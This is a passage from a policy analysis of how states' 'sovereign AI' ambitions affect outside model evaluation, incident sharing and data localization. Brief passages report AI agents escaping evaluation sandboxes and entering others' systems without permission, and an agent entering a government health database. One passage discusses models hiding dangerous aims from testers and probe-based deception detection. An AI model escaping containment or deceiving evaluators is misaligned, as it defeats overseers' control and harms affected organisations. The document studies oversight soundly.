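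None of these mentions sovereignty, and none includes outside testing, incident reports or a capability limit. This broad gathering therefore produced very little on safety constraints even without a sovereignty clause in its main conclusions. Its results look much more like New Delhi's than September's, which suggests that a universal audience and the timing mattered more than the wording. The comparison is rough, because two co-chairs wrote the summary and no government had to endorse it.

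The second Global Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, should have a similar format to the first and many of the same delegations, but it will take place after the incidents. If the co-chairs then report agreement on shared incident reporting, the incidents will have persuaded governments when changes of wording had not. If the delegations still agree only on access and capacity, something more durable is holding them back, and the records may show whether objectors cite authority, cost or distrust.

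### The Security Council, 23 September 2026

Two days after the call appeared, France used its month as president of the Security Council to hold a meeting on AI and international security. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, New York University, 2026) calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring the subject within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

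The company heads who addressed the Council asked for several of the constraints discussed here. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their proposals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted systems that would let states evaluate frontier models and verify one another's commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share information about emerging threats. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company was the victim in July, suggested requiring the full record of an AI agent's actions to be shared. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them.

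Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes him as saying that rapid progress at the frontier is no reason to press the pause button. He also warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. He was rejecting a limit on capabilities in the first statement and a global decision-maker in the second.

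This is a problem for the simplest version of the claim that interests decide. If Washington opposed international checks mainly to spare its leading companies, it is odd that the heads of two of them had just asked for such checks. Executives may be more enthusiastic in public than in private, and Google and Meta stayed out of the November declaration. The government also has interests that companies lack. It might worry that an international evaluator would learn things that help China's military, while OpenAI might mostly notice that the evaluator was also testing its competitors. Still, the American position probably involves more than company profits, and dislike of outside authority is a good candidate for the rest.

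Russia's statement came closest to a pure claim of non-interference. 尚 and 谭 report that Russia's deputy representative said the first way to reduce the risks is to ensure human control over what AI does, and that states should decide on those controls nationally. The representative also said international dialogue should be intergovernmental, inclusive and based on consensus. Consensus would let any one government block a rule, and an intergovernmental format would presumably leave less room for the scientists and executives who had just spoken.

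Russia objected to anyone else setting controls on AI, although strict limits on frontier models might serve its narrow interests, since they would cost Russian companies few sales. This fits the prediction that a state that strongly frames AI as a matter of sovereignty refuses outside authority even when refusal gains it little. But Russia may want to keep its military uses of AI free of scrutiny, and it has reason to expect that Western governments would dominate any new inspectorate. The reported statement is also very short, and it is better evidence of what Russia wants to say in the Council than of how it would treat a specific offer.

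China supported international governance and invoked national autonomy in the same speech. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that Fu Cong, China's ambassador, said every country has the right to choose AI technologies, products and services according to its own needs. Fu criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, and called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency responses and cross-border cooperation against AI risks, with the UN as the main channel. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) adds that China wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight, and that Fu warned against "digital hegemony".

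China returned to the theme at another Council debate on 24 November. Fu opposed using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their affairs, and in the same passage called for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026). In both speeches, China presented a stronger country's technology, rather than a safety inspector, as the threat to sovereignty.

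People who think sovereignty framing can help would hope to hear this from Beijing, but its value as evidence depends on what "UN-based governance" would require. China asks for frameworks with broad consensus and holds a veto in the Security Council, so it could block any Council measure it disliked. Neither of Fu's speeches, as reported, included an offer to give foreign evaluators access to a Chinese laboratory. China also promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, where it would have considerable influence. Its support for international institutions could be sincere and still depend on its expecting to shape them.

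Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to market forces. Their statements do differ in this way, with one country praising global governance and the other rejecting it, but neither signed the September call or the November declaration, the two texts with the most safety content.

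### "Innovation sovereignty"

Three months before the Council met, the Trump administration offered its own definition of sovereignty in AI. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented it on 25 June 2026 at the second summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains. Helberg criticised "digital sovereignty", which he described as the belief that a country should build and control every layer of its technology at home. He argued that the real measure of sovereignty is the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, which he called "innovation sovereignty".

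Under this definition, a country gains sovereignty by working with American companies. A capability limit would directly reduce that sovereignty because it would stop someone from making a breakthrough. An incident report would hardly affect it, and a foreign evaluator would affect it only by causing delay or revealing secrets. A government that took the definition literally would therefore have much more reason to resist limits than information sharing.

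Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, went further at the same event. He wanted to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing in bodies such as the UN and the organisation that China promotes. This position rejects global governance bodies regardless of what they might do. More than twenty countries supported the American initiative, which presents AI as an opportunity and favours light regulation. About as many signed the strict September call, within three months of the American initiative.

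The United States appears to have adopted the phrase "innovation sovereignty" for a policy it already had. It turned down the Paris statement in February 2025, sixteen months before Helberg spoke, and the arguments for free enterprise were already familiar. It may have chosen the phrase because so many other governments had started to want sovereignty and it wanted to sell them AI. But the administration was already suspicious of international institutions before it used the phrase, and the timing doesn't rule out that this suspicion influenced the policy.

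An agreement from the same autumn suggests that the American objection is narrower than the speeches imply. The Center on International Cooperation lists a limited deal between the United States and China on AI incidents among the main developments of the UN's September week. The two governments would not sign a multilateral text on shared incident reporting, but they were prepared to deal with each other on the same subject. In a bilateral deal, each gets something specific from the other, and no international official gains a say over either. This fits the earlier argument that governments suspicious of international bodies still cooperate in pairs. It also fits simple self-interest, since the incidents that most worry Washington and Beijing are likely to involve each other's AI.

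### Sovereignty as a reason to ask for rules

Governments without frontier developers often invoke sovereignty to ask for more international rules. In September 2025, well before the incidents, the Security Council held an open debate on AI, and the UN published an automatic transcript as *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (United Nations, 2025). Algeria's foreign minister named three concerns that the Global Dialogue would have to address, starting with sovereignty. The minister suggested that the UN's convention against cybercrime could help states keep authority over their data. The second concern was security, and the minister asked for clear rules on military AI and for human control over lethal force.

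Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism" in Africa and praised a continental strategy that prioritizes data sovereignty. The president also proposed global standards for the responsible use of AI and mechanisms to hold those who misuse it accountable. Neither speaker seems to have seen any tension between sovereignty and global rules. Both saw dependence on technology and data held elsewhere as the danger to sovereignty, and rules as part of the protection against it.

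At the same debate, Bengio told governments to be careful not to "cede our collective human and national sovereignty to companies" or to the models they deploy. He then argued that agreements between states that do not trust each other would need technical means of verification, as nuclear agreements did. Liberia's representative made a similar appeal to sovereignty at the September 2026 meeting, saying that any technology that affects warfare, sovereignty and geopolitical stability falls within the Council's remit, The News International reports. Liberia was giving sovereignty as a reason for the Council to act, whereas governments that want to keep the UN out of a subject usually say that sovereignty puts it beyond the UN's reach.

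In 2025 Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Council that a few countries and private companies held immense power over AI, and that the world needed a governance framework to limit the harm. In November 2026 Sierra Leone became one of the nine countries that signed the Paris Declaration. The declaration's evaluation duties fall on developers of frontier models, and Sierra Leone has no such developers. The incident-reporting duties are a slightly better test of its willingness to accept constraints, because it could suffer an attack on a government network and might prefer to keep it quiet. By late November pressure for firmer commitments was growing, and the UN Secretary-General urged countries to establish AI safety safeguards within a year, as Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports.

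## Whether states that pursue sovereign AI let outsiders evaluate models

Signing a declaration is easy for a government, so how it treats outside testers is better evidence of which safety constraints it will accept. France, the United Kingdom, Canada, India, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, China and the United States all promote AI of their own, and all have developers whose models outsiders might want to evaluate.

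In most of these countries, the developer decides whether to invite a foreign tester. This makes government refusals hard to observe, because a government can refuse only if someone asks it.

### Eight national programmes

Most spending figures in the table come from Chavez's November 2024 survey, so they reflect the programmes' early stages and may be well below current costs. The Indian figure is Chavez's own estimate. "None known" means no such access is public, though a company may have a private arrangement.

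| State | What it treats as sovereign | What it spends or builds | Who tests models | Foreign or international access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Domestic computing power and French models | About $44 million to refit the Jean Zay supercomputer; support for Mistral | INESIA, a national evaluation institute; the EU's AI Office | The AI Office, by law |
| United Kingdom | Being an AI "maker" and not only a "taker" | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit | The AI Security Institute, by agreement with companies | Joint work with American evaluators |
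| Canada | Computing power that the government can allocate | About $1.5 billion for computing; support for Cohere | The Canadian AI Safety Institute, by agreement | None known for unreleased models |
| India | Technological self-reliance | 10,000 chips, at perhaps $250–300 million | A national safety institute, under voluntary guidelines | None known |
| United Arab Emirates | Ownership of infrastructure and models | The Falcon models; a $300 million foundation for open AI | Mainly the developers | None known, though Microsoft runs some of the infrastructure |
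| South Korea | National foundation models | Five teams chosen to build them | A national safety institute, alongside a law in force since January 2026 | None known for unreleased models |
| China | Control over technology and information | A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan | Its own regulators | None known for unreleased models |
| United States | Technological dominance and "innovation sovereignty" | A plan with 103 recommendations; companies pay for most models | A federal testing centre, by agreement | The British institute, by agreement with companies |

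These governments have different aims. Canada wants to decide who gets scarce computing power, partly so that researchers and start-ups can afford it. The Emirates use their foundation to support foreign partnerships around open models. The American plan, published in July 2025, describes "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Foreign testing would not threaten the Canadian or Emirati aims, but it might threaten the American one if the tests delayed a release or revealed a method.

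National security is the motive most likely to keep testers out. Tanner and colleagues describe governments' fear that a foreign company handling military data could leak intelligence or interfere remotely. An evaluator who studies a model's internals could also learn things of military value. But a government that tolerates foreign suppliers has less reason to object to testers on these grounds, because a cloud supplier handles its data every day for years, while a tester might need a few weeks with one model.

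Chavez found that most government-backed models are open, which was surprising for projects meant to increase national control. Governments publish their models to attract more users and spread their country's language and influence. In doing so, they also give up control over who tests the models. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of several models from China's DeepSeek. CAISI could download the models, so it did not need Beijing's permission.

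Outsiders have therefore examined Chinese models more freely than many closed American ones, although China is hardly more willing to admit inspectors. Tests of a published model come too late to prevent its release, and outsiders learn little from them about how the developer trained the model or about stronger versions it hasn't released. Access to unreleased models is a better sign of willingness because someone has to grant it.

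France and Canada both helped to finance a leading AI developer, so they are useful cases for the argument about national champions. If that argument is right, we would expect them to protect Mistral and Cohere from foreign testers. Neither government is known to have done so, and both companies signed the Paris Declaration, which supports third-party evaluation. But no foreign institute is known to have asked for an unreleased Cohere model and been refused, so the Canadian government's attitude remains largely untested.

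### The International Network

Government evaluators already cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members changed the name after meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

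In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on three public sets of questions covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. According to the network's account of the pilot, experts met weekly and recorded choices that could affect the scores, such as how much randomness to allow in the answers and how long an answer could be. They also ran the model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to see how the tools could work together.

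This work matters because two institutes can test the same model and get different scores for technical reasons. Until they understand why, neither has much reason to trust the other's results. But anybody could already download the model, and the questions did not measure dangerous abilities, so no government had to let foreigners see anything secret.

Two later exercises dealt more directly with safety. One examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The other examined AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The problems it studied included leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

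Britain, Japan and Singapore led both exercises. Singapore and Japan also have sovereign AI programmes, and the exercise on languages suits their purpose particularly well. Chavez reports that the developers of Singapore's SEA-LION models worried about a "West Coast American bias" in foreign models. That concern about sovereignty gives a government good reason to work with others to test whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Thai or Vietnamese.

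The United States took part in the 2024 pilot, but the Australian account of the later exercise on languages lists only the other nine members. The list of participants in the exercise on agents, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published with the results, also omits the United States. The Trump administration took office between the pilot and these exercises, and its suspicion of international bodies could explain the absence. So could a shortage of staff or a preference for working with Britain alone.

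In July 2026 the members met in Seoul with companies and civil society groups (UK AISI, 2026). The Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, also issued a best-practice document that month, which calls third-party evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption" of advanced AI (NAAIMES, 2026). The members share methods, settings and lessons from joint tests. The published accounts describe no obligation to hand over an unreleased model or let another member's staff into a laboratory, so states give up almost no sovereignty by joining.

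China, India and the United Arab Emirates are not members of the joint testing group. Their absence is weak evidence that they refused to join, because they may not have been invited. India has a national safety institute and hosted the 2026 AI summit, so it could probably contribute if both sides wanted it to. China and the members might each worry about what the other would learn from shared tests.

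### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act goes much further than the Network, because it gives an authority outside national governments a legal right to examine models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

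The developer does most of this testing itself. But the AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or source code. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or refusing access.

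These duties apply to any developer that puts such a model on the European market, wherever it has its headquarters. An American company must appoint a representative in the Union and could have to open a model to European evaluators. It can avoid this by staying out of the European market, but that would be expensive.

The EU AI Act is a concession for France because Mistral must answer to an office in Brussels that the French government does not control, although France has a vote on changes to the law. A government can evidently pay for national AI and still live under binding rules it argued against, at least when it belongs to a union that already makes much of its economic law.

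The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company operates them, so member states keep full control of this area. The AI Office can examine a model that Mistral sells to the public, but not a system that a company builds only for the French army. The exclusion is consistent with the idea that sovereignty framing matters most in defence. It is also consistent with states simply wanting secrecy, and the two explanations would be hard to separate here.

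The duties for these models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. As of December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for four months, so it was too early to know how often the Office would demand access or how the US government would react if the Office made a large American company comply.

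The depth of access matters as well. In Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, an analysis of 21 rules and frameworks, access has five levels. At the lowest, a tester can only send prompts and read the answers. At higher levels the tester sees company documents, and then parts of the model's internal workings. If *A* is the level that a rule's evidence presumes and *V* is the level that independent evaluators can routinely get, there is an "audit gap" whenever

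$$V < A.$$

Seth and Sankarapu looked closely at seven rules and found none for which evaluators had enough access to check every claim. They judge that evaluators could partly close the gap for the EU, South Korea and India if developers gave them more structured access. The gap is wider for California's SB 53, which requires claims about catastrophic risk that outsiders mostly can't check.

They reason that a model hiding a dangerous aim during a test gives the same answers as a model without one. Examining the model's internals can help. In one set of experiments they cite, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. The experimenters had access to the model's weights and activations, which evaluators working under current rules do not have. A government that lets foreigners type questions into a model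 has therefore accepted much less scrutiny than one that lets them study its internals.

### British testers and American models

The UK AI Security Institute is the clearest example of one state's evaluators testing another state's models before release. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. OpenAI later gave the institute access to prototype safeguards and to versions of its models with some protections removed, so that testers could look for weaknesses in each part of the safeguards.

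Companies give access voluntarily, as Seth and Sankarapu point out. The institute and the company agree on what the testers may use and for how long. The institute reports what it finds, and the company decides what to fix and whether to release the model. In return, the company gets free advice from specialists, some of whom can draw on government knowledge of cyberattacks or biological weapons that a private firm would struggle to get.

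Letting British evaluators test American models takes little control away from the United States, because no British official can block an American release. The security risk could be greater, since the testers may learn what an unreleased model can do. The US government presumably accepts this risk because Britain is a close ally with which it already shares intelligence. The arrangement does not show that the United States would admit evaluators from a neutral country or an international body on the same terms, and it would almost certainly refuse Chinese evaluators.

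Either the company or the US government could end the arrangement. A company might withdraw if the institute published something embarrassing, leaked a secret or took so long that a competitor released first. Accidents also strain testing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. After such an accident, a developer may want tighter control over where its models run and who runs them.

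The American government could also cut off access for its own reasons. In June 2026 it blocked Anthropic's Fable model, showing that it can intervene in who uses an American system. Newsday (2026) reports that in the same month the president signed an order that lets federal officials vet advanced models for up to a month before release if the developer agrees. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to the president in September, objects that the framework for these reviews is confidential and gives the federal government priority access.

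Giving the US government priority need not exclude the UK. The two governments have tested models together before, and a month is long enough for both to do some work. But if American officials began to treat a model's capabilities as a state secret, companies might need permission to show the model to foreigners. British testers would then depend on the voluntary agreement of both the company and the US government, which has told the UN it opposes global governance of AI.

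Most of the frontier models that the British institute examines belong to American companies, and even London-based Google DeepMind has an American owner. Britain's enthusiasm for testing is therefore limited evidence that it would accept being tested itself. Its response if Washington asked to examine a model built by the Sovereign AI Unit would be better evidence.

### Auditors hired by American companies

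On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later reports list under SpaceX.

Mascellino describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

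The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulation, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation by the industry and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

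The accord arguably prepares for outside evaluation. Auditors need records, so companies will have to document their controls and who is responsible for them. A foreign or international evaluator could later use the same records. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law. The four layers don't require the auditor to be American, so a company could hire a European firm.

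However, the company chooses and pays the auditor, who reports to the company's board. The auditor's main task is to judge whether the company's controls work, so a company with well-documented controls could pass even if its model has dangerous abilities that nobody has found. No other government has a right to see the results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a similar concern about promises of access, namely how to ensure that outside evaluators' results are useful.

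Companies normally pay their own auditors in finance, but the state inspects those auditors, and the US government spent years demanding the right to inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. The accord has no body that inspects auditors. In its present form it mainly replaces international oversight, since it lets the administration point to independent checks without giving any outside government authority. It could become preparation for international oversight if the companies published the auditors' findings or agreed to accept auditors approved by an allied institute.

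### China's framework

On 14 September 2026, two weeks before the accord, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped write the framework, and that it updates versions from 2024 and 2025.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides AI risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and secondary effects on society. It pairs these risks with technical countermeasures and adds guidelines for developers, operators and users. Its appendices cover how to grade risks and manage AI agents. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people need to watch whether it will develop beyond what they can foresee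 and control. Many Western evaluators share this worry. The framework nonetheless makes innovation the first priority.

The framework isn't binding law. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng (文禹衡) calls it a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise companies. This may make it more demanding in practice than its legal status suggests. A Chinese developer that ignored a standard its regulator helped produce would run a considerable risk, whereas an American company that missed a date in the accord might suffer only bad publicity.

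Several features of the text could help a future outside evaluator. TC260 published it in Chinese and English, and one of its principles is openness and cooperation for "joint governance". If Chinese and foreign testers used the same risk grades, they could at least discuss the same dangers in similar terms.

But the framework's headings cover national institutions, regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new technology) and company management. None is about foreign or international evaluators, though a section on deepening consensus comes closest. So for now, the framework strengthens the oversight that China's regulators already carry out, without opening it to anyone else. Beijing could use it to prepare for international checks, and the first sign would probably be an offer to test the same model jointly with a foreign institute and compare results.

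In both the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, the people who check the most advanced models therefore answer to someone within the country. The United States relies on companies and the auditors they hire, while China relies on regulators.

### Less, more or about as often?

Membership of the Network is the easiest measure to count. Five of the eight states are members, while China, India and the Emirates are not. Suppose we divide the eight into those that make stronger claims to national control (China, France, India and the United States) and those that rely more openly on partners (Britain, Canada, South Korea and the Emirates). The first group has two members and the second has three. If the three non-members were assigned to the groups at random, at least two would land in the first group half the time.

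Even a much clearer pattern would prove little. If all three absentees had been in the group with stronger claims, the probability of that happening by chance would still be

$$\frac{\binom{4}{3}}{\binom{8}{3}} = \frac{4}{56} \approx 7\%.$$

With two groups of four and only three absentees in total, no result could have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The sorting into groups is also debatable. Alliances explain membership at least as well as sovereignty does, because most members are allies or close partners of the United States.

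Access to unreleased models is a better measure, but there are even fewer cases to examine. France accepts, by law, an evaluator it does not control, and the United States leaves its companies free to invite British testers. Both governments are among those that talk most about national control or dominance. They are also among the few with frontier developers that foreigners are eager to examine, so the pattern may reflect demand for access more than willingness to give it.

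Comparing a country with itself over time avoids some of these problems. Britain announced its Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 and became the Network's coordinator at the end of that year, so the programme did not make it withdraw. The United States took part in the 2024 pilot but was missing from the next two lists, as its government grew more hostile to international bodies. British institute staff nevertheless kept their access to American companies. A change in sovereignty language may affect joint work between governments more than it affects companies' invitations to evaluators.

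Sovereignty could also affect how much evaluators see after a state admits them. Seth and Sankarapu list "sovereign competitiveness" among three pressures that favour quick tests of a model's answers over slower study of its internals, though they do not claim to have proved that it causes this imbalance. If they are right, counting the evaluators a state admits would miss most of sovereignty's effect.

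The comparison also lacks a proper control group. Almost every state with an advanced developer now has some kind of sovereign AI programme, and states without a programme, such as many small importers, have few models that anyone would ask to test. On the public record, states with sovereign programmes admit outside evaluators about as often as their alliances and industries would suggest, with no sign of a general refusal. But eight states, only two of them with known foreign or supranational access to unreleased models, are far too few to show whether the programmes make governments more or less willing to allow outside evaluation.

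## What data localization laws do to information sharing

A foreign government learns little from an AI test or an accident report if the developer is not allowed to send it abroad. Many countries have data localization laws, which require companies to keep data in the country or get permission before exporting it. Governments often defend these laws as protecting "data sovereignty", so the laws show what can happen to information sharing when appeals to sovereignty are written into law. Legislators wrote most of them for bank records and customer files, without AI accidents in mind.

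The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counted 100 data localization measures in 40 countries by early 2023. Its paper *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* found that more than two-thirds of them both required data to be stored locally and banned sending it abroad. This appears to be the most recent OECD count, and the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) was still citing it in March 2026. The number is probably higher now.

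Some governments take a milder approach and let companies store data anywhere as long as the authorities can get access to it. A Hinrich Foundation summary of the OECD's work describes a growing number of these rules, mostly in OECD countries. So a government that only wants to inspect its companies' records doesn't have to require companies to store them in the country.

### What the laws forbid

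China's Data Security Law took effect in September 2021. Article 36 makes the Chinese authorities responsible for handling data requests from foreign courts and law enforcement bodies, under Chinese law and any relevant treaties (China Daily, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). Nobody in China may give these foreign bodies data stored in the country without the Chinese authorities' approval. Violators can be fined up to 5 million yuan, or about $700,000 (Clifford Chance, *PRC Data Security Law*, 2021). Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, applies the same rule to personal information.

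Early drafts of article 36 covered only data that a foreign agency had requested. The law firm Global Law Office (2021) points out that legislators dropped this condition, so the final version also covers data that a company volunteers. For AI incidents this is a large extension, because a warning is most useful before anyone abroad knows to ask for it.

The article does not define "law enforcement". The EU's AI Office can fine developers, so it would probably count as a law enforcement body. The UK's AI Security Institute can't punish anyone, so a Chinese company could argue that it is free to write to the institute, though a cautious lawyer would probably advise asking permission first.

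Russia's law 242-FZ, in force since 2015, requires companies that collect Russians' personal data to record and store it in databases in Russia. They can send copies abroad, but since 2023 they have had to notify the regulator first, and the regulator can forbid the transfer. The law covers only personal data, so an incident report that names nobody falls outside it.

India has tried two different approaches. In 2018 its central bank ordered payment companies to store their transaction data only in India. A company may process a payment abroad but must delete the foreign copy within a day, and it needs the central bank's approval to share data with a foreign regulator. The data protection act of 2023, by contrast, lets personal data go to any country that the government has not restricted. Rules issued in November 2025 allow the government to set conditions on making the data available to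 foreign states and to order the most significant data handlers to keep certain categories in India. These powers are due to apply from May 2027.

The United States has no general localization law, but since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has restricted commercial deals that would give six "countries of concern", including China and Russia, bulk access to sensitive personal data. The threshold is 10,000 people for health records and 100 for human genomes. A company may store the data outside the United States, and a British firm can buy it if it promises not to resell it to those six countries. A government evidently doesn't need to invoke sovereignty to restrict what companies send to a rival country, since American officials justify this rule by national security and seldom mention sovereignty.

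The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows personal data to leave the EU if the European Commission has found the destination's protection adequate, or if the sender uses approved safeguards such as standard contracts. Exceptions allow some other transfers, including for important reasons of public interest. An order from a foreign court or agency does not by itself justify a transfer. A European company can usually judge for itself whether it meets these conditions, whereas a Chinese company must get official approval before sending data to a foreign enforcement body.

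Lawyers, including Chen (2025) in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, often call article 36 a "blocking statute". The name is a little misleading, because Chinese officials can approve any transfer they like. Skadden's *SEC Approves PCAOB Rule Establishing Framework for Determinations* (2021) uses a better term, "gatekeeper laws", for rules that let an auditor send its papers to an American regulator only through a local regulator. Such laws specify who must authorize sharing. China's 2021 rules on software flaws are closer to a true blocking law, which forbids sharing no matter who approves it, because they bar companies from giving information about undisclosed flaws to any foreign organisation except the product's maker.

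A government can't plausibly blame a gatekeeper law for its own silence, because its officials can approve the transfer or pass the information on themselves. The law does take away a company's freedom to warn foreigners when its government objects. These laws therefore reduce sharing mainly where the government is already reluctant to share.

### The path of an incident report

Suppose a Chinese developer's AI agent escapes a test environment and enters a German hospital's network. The developer sells the model in Europe, and the model is powerful enough that the AI Act requires the developer to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer has a two-page report that names no one, a test log that includes the health records of 20,000 people, and the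 model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

Suppose an American developer has the same accident in a Chinese hospital and wants to report it to a Chinese regulator. Its log contains the health records of 20,000 Americans. The table compares China's data laws with the American rule on bulk data.

| What the developer wants to send | Chinese developer to the EU's AI Office | American developer to a Chinese regulator |
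|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Probably needs approval under article 36; no deadline for an answer | May leave at once |
| Test log with health records | Probably needs approval under articles 36 and 41, and a security assessment that takes about 57 working days, or longer if complicated | Needs a licence if it forms part of a commercial deal; the Justice Department aims to reply within 45 days |
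| Model weights | Probably need approval under article 36; no deadline for an answer | Usually outside the rule, unless the model can reproduce sensitive data from its training |

The Chinese developer's report to the AI Office is its shortest document but may cause it the most trouble. The report contains nothing private, but the AI Office is probably a law enforcement body, so the developer needs approval to send it. Article 36 does not name the approving authority, which for an AI company would probably be the internet regulator, perhaps after consulting the ministry for industry. If no answer comes within five days, the developer must break either European or Chinese rules. Withholding the report would be safer under article 36, which penalises unauthorised sharing but not a failure to share.

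The internet regulator also has to assess the transfer, because the log holds sensitive information on more than 10,000 people. Officials have 5 working days to check that the application is complete, 7 to decide whether to accept it and 45 to assess it, a total of more than eleven weeks. The developer could avoid the assessment by deleting the health records, which the AI Office might not need anyway.

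The American rule covers anonymised data too, so the American developer could not avoid it by deleting only the patients' names. But the rule applies to commercial dealings, so it may not cover a log that a company gives a regulator free of charge. It also exempts the US government's official business, so American officials could pass the log on themselves.

Weights are the most sensitive of the three, and either country's export controls or secrecy laws could stop them from leaving the country even if its data laws allowed it. But if a company has already published its model, anyone can download the weights. The AI Office could then get them immediately and still have to wait for permission to read a two-page account of what the model had done.

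These delays apply only to companies. Chinese law requires companies to inform their own government quickly, and Clifford Chance notes that makers of network products have two days to report a flaw to the industry ministry. Beijing might know about the hospital within days, and a Chinese official could call Brussels that evening. Localization laws don't prevent governments from keeping the promises many made in 2026 to share information about incidents. The laws may even help by ensuring that the government has information to share. But other countries then depend on one government's goodwill and lose the chance of a direct warning from a worried company.

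### How China came to admit American audit inspectors

The closest precedent for outside evaluation comes from accounting. After a series of corporate frauds, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Many of those companies are foreign, so the board inspects auditors in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for nearly twenty years it could not properly inspect those in China.

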